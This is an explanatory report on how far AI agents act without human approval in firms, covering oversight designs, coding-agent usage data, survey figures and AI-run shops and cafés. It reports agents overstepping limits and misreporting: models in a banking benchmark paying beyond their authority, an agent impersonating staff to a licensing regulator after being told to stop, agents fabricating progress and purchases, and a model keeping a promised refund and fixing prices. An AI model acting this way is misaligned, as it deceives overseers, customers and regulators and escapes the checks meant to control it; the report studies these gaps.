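# Unsupervised AI in organisations: its expected growth over the next five to ten years and the gaps in oversight

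## What is an unsupervised AI role?

An unsupervised AI role is a continuing job in an organisation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides and acts without a person approving each action. The job might be answering complaints, fixing software faults, paying bills or moving pallets around a warehouse. People may still check the work occasionally. If they review only exceptions or a sample, "minimally supervised" is more accurate.

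Firms drop step-by-step approval because it uses up the time that the system was supposed to save. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She is more or less doing her own correspondence again if she checks every reply, but if she checks none, an unpublished result may reach a journalist before she finds out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, makes the general point that it is harder for people to step in before a failure does harm when agents act on their own.

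### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal by using software tools or machines. No single definition is generally accepted, but the ones in use overlap. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, lists the common features as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* includes systems that act in physical as well as virtual surroundings, so a warehouse robot can count.

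A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, while an agent carries out the task itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes the two by the number of steps they take. A basic chatbot produces one output per query, whereas an agent works through many steps that nobody has individually programmed or directed.

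A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) receives instructions and a list of tools, which are pieces of software it can call. One tool might look up an invoice, and another might send a payment order. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again, until the task is finished or something stops it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the surrounding software the "harness". The harness is important for supervision because the model cannot make a payment without it. The harness holds the passwords and permissions, and a firm can insert checks there.

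Older automation also acts without a person approving each step. A conventional accounts program may follow a rule such as "if the invoice matches the purchase order, pay on the due date; otherwise send it to a clerk". A programmer wrote both branches, so anyone can read beforehand what the program will do. If a supplier splits one order into two deliveries and bills for both together, an agent might search the firm's emails, find a delivery note, treat the bill as correct and pay it. No programmer wrote a rule for that case or could have listed every case like it, so testing before launch cannot cover everything an agent may do.

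*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) concludes that agents which run predefined workflows may need little oversight, while those that act independently may need much more. This holds only if the stakes are equal. A rule-bound program that handles a company's whole payroll deserves more attention than an independent agent that books meeting rooms. The distinction is also blurry, since most business systems, according to IMDA, combine fixed rules with some freedom to choose.

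### Capability, freedom and criticality

Capability is how well a system performs a task. Freedom, which researchers usually call autonomy, is how much the system may do without a person. Criticality is a property of the role, which is critical if an error in it can cause serious or irreversible loss, injury or disruption. People often confuse these when they argue about AI, for example by assuming that a more capable model necessarily has more freedom.

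An unsupervised AI need not be very capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that designers make. It describes a hypothetical agent that can only call a calculator, yet runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A far more capable agent, with a web browser and a code editor, may stop and consult its user before every step.

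*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that the oil company ExxonMobil deliberately gives less autonomy than they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because a wrong conclusion could endanger workers or expensive equipment. Zheng and colleagues compare this with ordinary employment, where a person may be able to do something and still need approval.

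An AI's level of autonomy also doesn't determine how risky its work is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. Claude scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The scores are a model's estimates, and some actions may have been simulations, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

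Small tasks can also become critical when there are many of them. An agent that misreads its records and pays 10,000 invoices of $40 twice has lost $400,000, though no single payment would have looked alarming.

### From approval to no approval

A manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) contains a blueprint for a similar agent. The agent reads each invoice, checks the supplier against the firm's records, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, flags any mismatch and prepares the payment. In the blueprint, it cannot release a payment above a threshold or change a supplier's stored details. Finance staff remain accountable for what the firm pays.

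In a scenario from *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating business agents, the approval threshold is $50,000 and a bill arrives for $75,000. The employee who forwards the bill can create payment requests but lacks the authority to approve one this large. The agent should therefore prepare the payment but release it only after someone with that authority approves it.

That is one of several arrangements. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) discusses another arrangement, the veto window, in which a payment goes out after a set time unless somebody objects. The main possibilities for the invoice agent are as follows.

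| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every payment | Each invoice beside its order and delivery record, before money moves | Any payment |
| Approval above $50,000 | The large invoices only | The $75,000 payment, but none of the small ones |
| Veto window of one hour | A live queue of outgoing payments | Any payment still in the queue |
| Review afterwards | Last week's log, or a sample of it | Future payments, by correcting the agent |
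| No human | Nothing in the ordinary course of work | Nothing, unless someone takes the agent out of service |

Approval of every payment puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The veto window puts a human on the loop, who watches and can step in while the system acts without waiting. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. They object to older scales of automation that make the move from gate to switch look like another small increase in machine authority. When nobody is available to review payments, a gate stops them all, whereas a switch lets them all through, including any fraudulent ones.

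Under the $50,000 threshold, only large bills need approval before they are paid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of layering, with individual approval above a certain value and lighter monitoring for the rest. This saves the approver's attention for the payments that matter most, but the 10,000 duplicated invoices would all fall below the threshold and be paid without approval.

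Reviewing a payment after it is made can improve later payments, but it cannot stop that one. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment "records consent too late". Whether the review comes before or after the transfer matters more than how much time passes. If the agent collects a day's payments and a clerk checks them before they go to the bank, the clerk can still stop any of them, but a check one minute after the transfer is too late.

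Even in the last row, somebody has usually set limits beforehand on which suppliers the agent may pay, how much it may spend, and when it must ask for help. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and consider it a necessary complement to watching the agent, at least when it acts too often for anyone to follow. It depends on someone inspecting the results and revising the limits, because without that review the firm has only automated the job.

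A limit also has to hold in practice, and an instruction to the agent may not be enough. In one test from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an accounts assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The document the assistant would open first gives the limit as 100,000, but a later notice cut it to 50,000, so the assistant should register the payment and leave it unapproved. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, records what leading models did when they needed approval for a particular amount. In 41 attempts they acted without approval or paid the wrong sum. In one, Google's Gemini read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. A firm that wants to enforce its limits should have the payment system itself refuse any transfer that lacks approval.

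### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a group drawn from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, add that it has to be deliberate. Somebody must have the task, and the measure of success is less harm, or less severe harm. (Their work responds in part to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.)

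Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain what a system did and bear the consequences. It requires an audience, which Shi and DiFranzo, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe as a forum that can question, judge and demand correction. A complete log of the invoice agent's actions may be excellent evidence for such a forum, but no one is accountable if a supplier whose money was misdirected has nobody to take the log to.

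A firm can have oversight without accountability. Suppose a clerk watches the payment queue and reliably stops bad payments. An outside vendor wrote the matching rules, the IT department runs the AI agent, and the finance department uses it. When a false invoice gets past the clerk, the vendor blames the firm's data, IT blames the vendor, and finance says it never configured anything. The firm has made none of them accountable for the error.

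An organisation can also easily make someone responsible for an AI agent's actions without giving them the means to prevent harm. For example, a finance director signs a policy that makes her answerable for every payment, but the agent pays through the night and she receives only a monthly total. If $75,000 goes to a fraudster, she must explain it and may lose her job over it, even though she could not have prevented it. Gaube and colleagues identify this situation as the most serious failing of badly designed oversight, because it looks like human control.

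The oversight gap is the difference between the checking a role needs, given its stakes, and the checking it gets. A weekly sample may be enough for an agent that buys stationery, but it leaves a wide gap if the agent pays for raw materials. The gap can open without any change to the agent, for example when the firm adds larger suppliers to its list, or when the number of invoices grows tenfold and there is still only one clerk to check them.

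Adding a person does not necessarily close it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only with power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For judging a particular job, it helps to divide knowledge into information and understanding, and to count time separately, since Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can undermine both knowledge and power. Effective oversight then needs four things from the firm:

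- information about what the agent is doing;
- enough understanding to recognise a mistake;
- time to act on it;
- power to intervene.

The clerk at the veto queue could lack any of them. The screen may show the amount but not that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. Or it may show the change, but the clerk may be too new to find it suspicious. If 400 payments pass through in an hour, the clerk has nine seconds for each. The stop button may only attach a note to a payment the bank has already received, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

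Self-control and intentions are harder to judge from a system diagram. A clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly has a reason not to check payments too closely, and anyone's attention wanders if the job is boring enough. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who must click "approve" on every payment, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but not overseeing anything.

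### When the agent is a robot

Much of what a software agent does stays inside computers, where a firm can often reverse it. Zheng and colleagues note that a firm can restore the earlier version of a program after a coding agent changes it, but cannot reverse commands that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. A payment may or may not be reversible, depending on whether the recipient returns the money.

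A robot's mistakes can damage objects and injure people, and restoring a backup of its software does not undo that harm. The injured person may also have had nothing to do with the system. A delivery driver crossing the yard, for example, did not choose the robot, has no access to its controls and may not know what it is about to do.

There is also less time to intervene. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from badly injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. That counts as oversight, but a firm can hardly plan on it. Baum and Laux discuss a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any human correction. A person can still adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are and at what distance they engage. An operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is in much the same position when any one robot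 is about to collide, and has to rely largely on speed limits, barriers and sensors that somebody chose in advance.

The division between robots and software is not strict, because software can also lead to physical actions that no one can undo. ExxonMobil's advisory agent moves no equipment itself, but an engineer could accept its recommendation and have a crew install equipment of the wrong size at the bottom of a well.

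## How much do AI agents already do unsupervised in firms?

Programmers already let AI agents do a lot of work without approving each step. In other occupations agents do much less, and the evidence is thinner. It comes mainly from AI developers' records of how customers use their agents, and from surveys of managers. The records are better evidence because they show what people did, whereas a manager may not know how staff have set up their software. But the most detailed records come from Anthropic and cover only its own customers.

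### Coding agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. In its original setup, it asked permission before changing a file or running a command, but users could turn this off.

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often they did so. People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

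Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but according to the study, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption shows only that somebody was watching at that moment, so the share of people watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption is unknown.

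Most turns were so short that skipping approvals hardly mattered. The median was about 45 seconds, so the programmer could still check the result within a minute. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Their length grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic infers from this that users had been giving Claude less freedom than it could handle.

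*SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions collected outside Anthropic, recorded longest turns similar to those in Anthropic's data, at 55 minutes for the top one in a thousand. Users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they interrupted or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Most of the correction therefore came after the agent had stopped, when the programmer saw what it had done. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two sources cover different users, which may explain the difference.

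Approvals and interruptions don't show who makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about five for people who knew little about the task and about twelve for experts. The people best able to check each step were therefore delegating the most steps per prompt.

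That study covered only interactive sessions, in which a person is typing. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use, such as when a script starts the agent, is a substantial share of the total. Those sessions are likely the least supervised, so the published figures probably understate how much Claude Code does alone.

For agents that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic can see individual actions but not whole jobs. In its February sample of nearly a million actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's checks showed that its classification model sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement, which would make 73% too high. However, a customer might review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot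 see.

### Automatic review becomes the default

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which a second AI model checks each proposed action in place of the user and blocks those that seem risky. At first, an administrator had to enable auto mode, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans.

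Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, and in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command. Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive as allowing everything.

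The 25% and the February study's 20% to 40% don't show a trend, because they measure different things. The February range is the share of sessions that ran with full automatic approval, broken down by the user's experience, while the 25% is the share of all sessions that began with the checks off.

Anthropic has since extended auto mode to nearly everyone. In late October, the company began making it the default in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans. Large firms came later, to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* reference guide as of late November, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for sessions opened in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. Any firm's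 administrators can turn auto mode off.

According to the guide, when a script starts Claude Code and nobody is at the keyboard, the agent refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule already allows it or the firm has chosen another mode. A firm that wants unattended work must therefore decide beforehand what the agent may do.

Auto mode still has checks. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. But the mode reduces human involvement in two ways. Claude asks for approval less often, and it is encouraged to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February study had called stopping to ask such questions an important kind of oversight.

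*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, gives some evidence of the new default's effect. It reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. However, the change doesn't show how many firms have kept the new default. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes, and usage figures for these would show whether Claude's users are typical.

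Other changes in the autumn made it easier for office staff to leave an agent working. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced that Claude could answer a question and then carry out a task in the same conversation. The work runs on Anthropic's computers and continues after the employee closes their laptop. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reported that existing corporate customers would get this by default from 16 November. The employee still receives a finished document or analysis to review.

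In programming, an AI can now do even the final review. A programmer normally submits a finished change as a "pull request", and a colleague approves it before it joins the shared code. Auto mode did not change this step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (23 November 2026) announced the launch of a test version of a product that reviews pull requests, fixes them, and approves those that the team's written policy allows. Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode where Claude's approval has no effect, so that they can see what it would have done.

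Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a small case at Anthropic that shows how little work may be left for humans. A customer had misunderstood a page of technical documentation. A product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing it, and Claude wrote a correction. An automated review found no serious problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, the change passed the approval policy, and it went live that evening.

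Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged between June and September, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. The fall is encouraging, but the reversal figure leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. Claude's review was also only one of several checks, so the figures don't show how well it would work alone.

### AI companies' own code

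AI companies may delegate more work to agents than most firms do, since they build the agents and their staff know how to use them. Google is the most informative case because it has published figures for both human involvement and the amount of code that AI writes.

Google reports that AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but that only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 had very little human involvement. People steered or contributed to the rest. These figures come from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, as summarised in *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

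The gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about the many announcements of how much code AI writes. A programmer might describe a change in detail, reject two attempts and accept the third. AI has then written all of the code, but the programmer has supervised the work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

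The 11.9% figure counts every change equally, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or adds a new payment system. It also doesn't distinguish a person who wrote half the change from one who gave a single instruction. Still, if Google, a leading AI company, leaves only about one change in eight largely to AI, large firms in other industries probably don't leave more. Some small firms may, since they have less to lose from a bad change than Google does.

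Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits much of its recent progress to AI systems that help develop their successors. But he told the Financial Times that human oversight would remain essential, as Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports.

### What surveys find

Surveys cover many more kinds of firm, but their quality varies and most of their sponsors sell something related. The consulting firm Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026, all of them directly involved in their organisation's AI work. Only 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents, which would include clear limits on what agents may decide, live monitoring, and records of what they did. 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.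 These figures are useful for judging preparedness, but they don't measure how many agents act without approval.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 senior technology executives in the United States and Britain (Mitchell, 2026, *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*). The executives reported 7,239,650 agents, of which 2,445,553, or 34%, were "fully autonomous". Only 7% of the organisations had named one person accountable for what their agents do.

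The totals are doubtful, despite looking exact. They average about 9,650 agents per executive surveyed. Either a few huge firms dominate the count or Gravitee scaled the answers up to cover other firms, and Mitchell doesn't explain which. It is also unclear what the executives counted as one agent.

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing employees' accounts and devices, surveyed organisations on how they oversee high-risk actions by AI. The company's *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share requiring a person to review such actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share allowing full autonomy rose from 11% to 26%. Another 44% relied mainly on automated review after the event.

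If these three answers were alternatives, as their total of 95% suggests, about 70% of organisations let agents take high-risk actions without a person's prior approval. That combines the headline 26% with the 44% that relied on later review. But Krishna gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the same organisations answered both times, so a different mix of respondents could explain much of the change. Her definition of high risk is also broad enough to cover anything an agent does directly in a critical database, a live system or a communication platform, so a routine message to colleagues might qualify.

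### Why the figures conflict

The percentages look as if they measure the same thing, but each source counts something different.

| Source | What it counts | Little or no human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code sessions by experienced users | Over 40% |
| Anthropic | Actions by agents built on Claude | About 27% |
| Google, in Tamindir | Code changes at Google DeepMind | 11.9% |
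| Gravitee, in Mitchell | Agents | 34% |
| JumpCloud, in Krishna | Organisations, for high-risk actions | 26% |

Suppose a firm has 100 agents. Ninety-nine sort incoming email without approval, and the other prepares supplier payments that a clerk must approve. Gravitee's method would count 99% of the firm's agents as fully autonomous, while JumpCloud's would count the firm among those that require human review of high-risk actions. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that a person must approve every payment the firm makes.

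The sources also define full autonomy differently. Gravitee calls an agent fully autonomous if it can make decisions and act without approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and scales, includes one on which full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that pays small invoices overnight, with a clerk checking a sample in the morning, is fully autonomous by Gravitee's definition but not by the stricter one. Gravitee nevertheless describes its 2.4 million agents as working without human oversight, which doesn't follow from its definition.

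Even an honest, well-informed manager can only describe the firm's policy, and staff may be approving requests as a formality. To find out, a firm would need the evidence that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists, such as how long people take to approve a request, how often they change or reject one, and whether they catch errors planted as a test. None of the three surveys measured this. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests, so a manager's statement that a person approves high-risk actions may be weak evidence of oversight.

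The sponsors probably have an interest in making agents look numerous and poorly controlled, since that helps sell tools for controlling them. Academic research is less alarming. Anthropic's February study cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that the agents firms regularly used tended to be simple and supervised by people. However, that survey predates auto mode, so its finding may no longer hold.

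### What firms delegate most and least

Software development accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample. Business analysis, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few percent. The sample somewhat exaggerates software's lead, because a coding agent may edit dozens of files in one job while a customer-service agent sends a single reply. But programming also suits agents unusually well. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical conclusion can take as much expertise as reaching it.

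Outside programming, agents worked most independently on mostly routine tasks where little was at stake. Sending meeting reminders and alerting staff to urgent emails each scored above 7 out of 10 for autonomy and below 2 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading was an exception, with 7.7 for autonomy, though it scored only 2.2 for risk and the trades may have been simulated.

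Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so most of them may have been fairly harmless.

The firms that Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for most of their programming but still have people approve or check some tasks. They are satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, so they probably delegate more than average. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning. The agent worked until 5 a.m. on a problem where a numerical score showed whether each attempt was an improvement. The same engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude comments on colleagues' code. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company where all 550 employees have Claude Code, a manager has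 configured it not to send messages or emails without his approval. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks every step himself when he works on systems that customers are using.

That last kind of work is the most critical of the three, because a mistake in a running system can affect customers before anyone reviews it. It is also becoming more common. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes releasing, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the same period.

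## Can an AI run a business by itself?

An AI can't yet run a business by itself, except perhaps a vending machine. Since 2025, a few companies and one journalist have put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. The agents have found suppliers, hired staff and kept shops open for months. But the shops and one café have mostly lost money, and people have still done the physical work and stepped in when something went wrong.

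Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has run most of the trials. Its main business is testing new models for the leading AI developers, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so it gains publicity whether its shops do well or badly.

### Vending machines

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers in the office chat. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The trial lasted a month, as Futurism reported, and the shop lost money.

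Claudius passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It promised only to keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

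The shop did much better later that year. By December, when Anthropic published a second report titled *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely had a loss-making week. It also had newer models, a record of what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. But it still had to check with a person before buying anything, and people often had to rescue it. Once, it was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

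Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. The agents started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that humans probably couldn't run the office vending machine much better than the AI did. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test that went less well, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. However, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before, and the supplies only just arrived in time.

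### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two employees. Luna handles the banking, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices and shifts. After about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

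The real loss is probably larger. If the takings went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and the AI model cost about $20,000. That leaves almost nothing for stock and two full-time wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

A human manager might have lost money too, but Andon Labs has no second shop run by a human for comparison. Sales came to about $4,000 a month, roughly half the rent. Luna also cost about $4,000 a month, probably less than a manager in San Francisco would earn. But Luna made things worse by charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

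Luna, an AI store manager, let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and then forgotten. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

The company's café in Stockholm opened on 18 April (Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe*, 2026). Baristas make and serve the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, manages almost everything else. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and secured a permit for outdoor seating. By May the café had made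 $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early loss is weak evidence of how well Mona runs the café.

Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported 50 to 80 customers a day in the café's first weeks. Some of them came out of curiosity, so a fall was likely under any manager. But Mona had also stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because too much of it was going to waste, and this reduced sales. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes groups of people coming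 in at lunchtime, finding nothing to eat except a packaged chocolate ball, and leaving.

Many of Mona's other mistakes were funny and cost little. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

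Mona's treatment of people was worse. One barista told the news agency AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did it again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A firm that misleads a regulator could lose its licence, whereas a wasted tomato order costs a few dollars.

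### Online companies

An AI agent can do more of the work in an online company, because there are no shelves to fill. Scientific American interviewed the journalist Evan Ratliff about HurumoAI, an online company he founded as an experiment, in which all of his co-founders and employees were AI agents. Their product was Sloth Surf, a joke web application that wastes time on the internet on its user's behalf.

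The agents soon reported progress on development, user testing and marketing. Ratliff said much of it "was all made up", according to Dataconomy, and he had to tell the agent acting as chief technology officer that he wanted to hear only about real things. The agents then treated the invented work as fact. This is especially dangerous when agents report to each other. If one agent records that users liked the product, another may plan a launch around tests that never took place. A manager who reads only the reports won't notice, because the reports agree with each other.

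Skyfall AI set out to test an AI chief executive on a company with real customers. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a business for up to $1 million, let its AI run it and double the revenue in six months (BetaKit, *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, 2026). By November it had bought three small digital businesses and put a group of agents called Steve to work on them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge.

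Skyfall AI reported these results itself and has not named the businesses. In its announcement, it gives the growth "over the last quarter" but says Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve. A small business can also double its revenue by winning a few customers. The business that is 3% down may be the more impressive result, since its revenue had been falling for five years and has stabilised.

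Skyfall calls Steve an AI chief executive, but a human owner sets the goals and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the action against a list of rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger.

Steve can also change its own instructions and code. During a website update, two agents kept passing the same job back and forth, so Steve gave a coordinating agent the power to settle such disputes. The fix was sensible, but each such change makes Steve a slightly different system from the one the owner tested.

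### Simulated businesses and offices

Testing AI in real shops is slow and expensive, and no two shops are alike. In a simulation, researchers can give many models the same business to run. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine, including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

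Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anyone choosing a manager by score would have picked Claude, but it made some of its money dishonestly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, and that it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival in a version with several competing machines.

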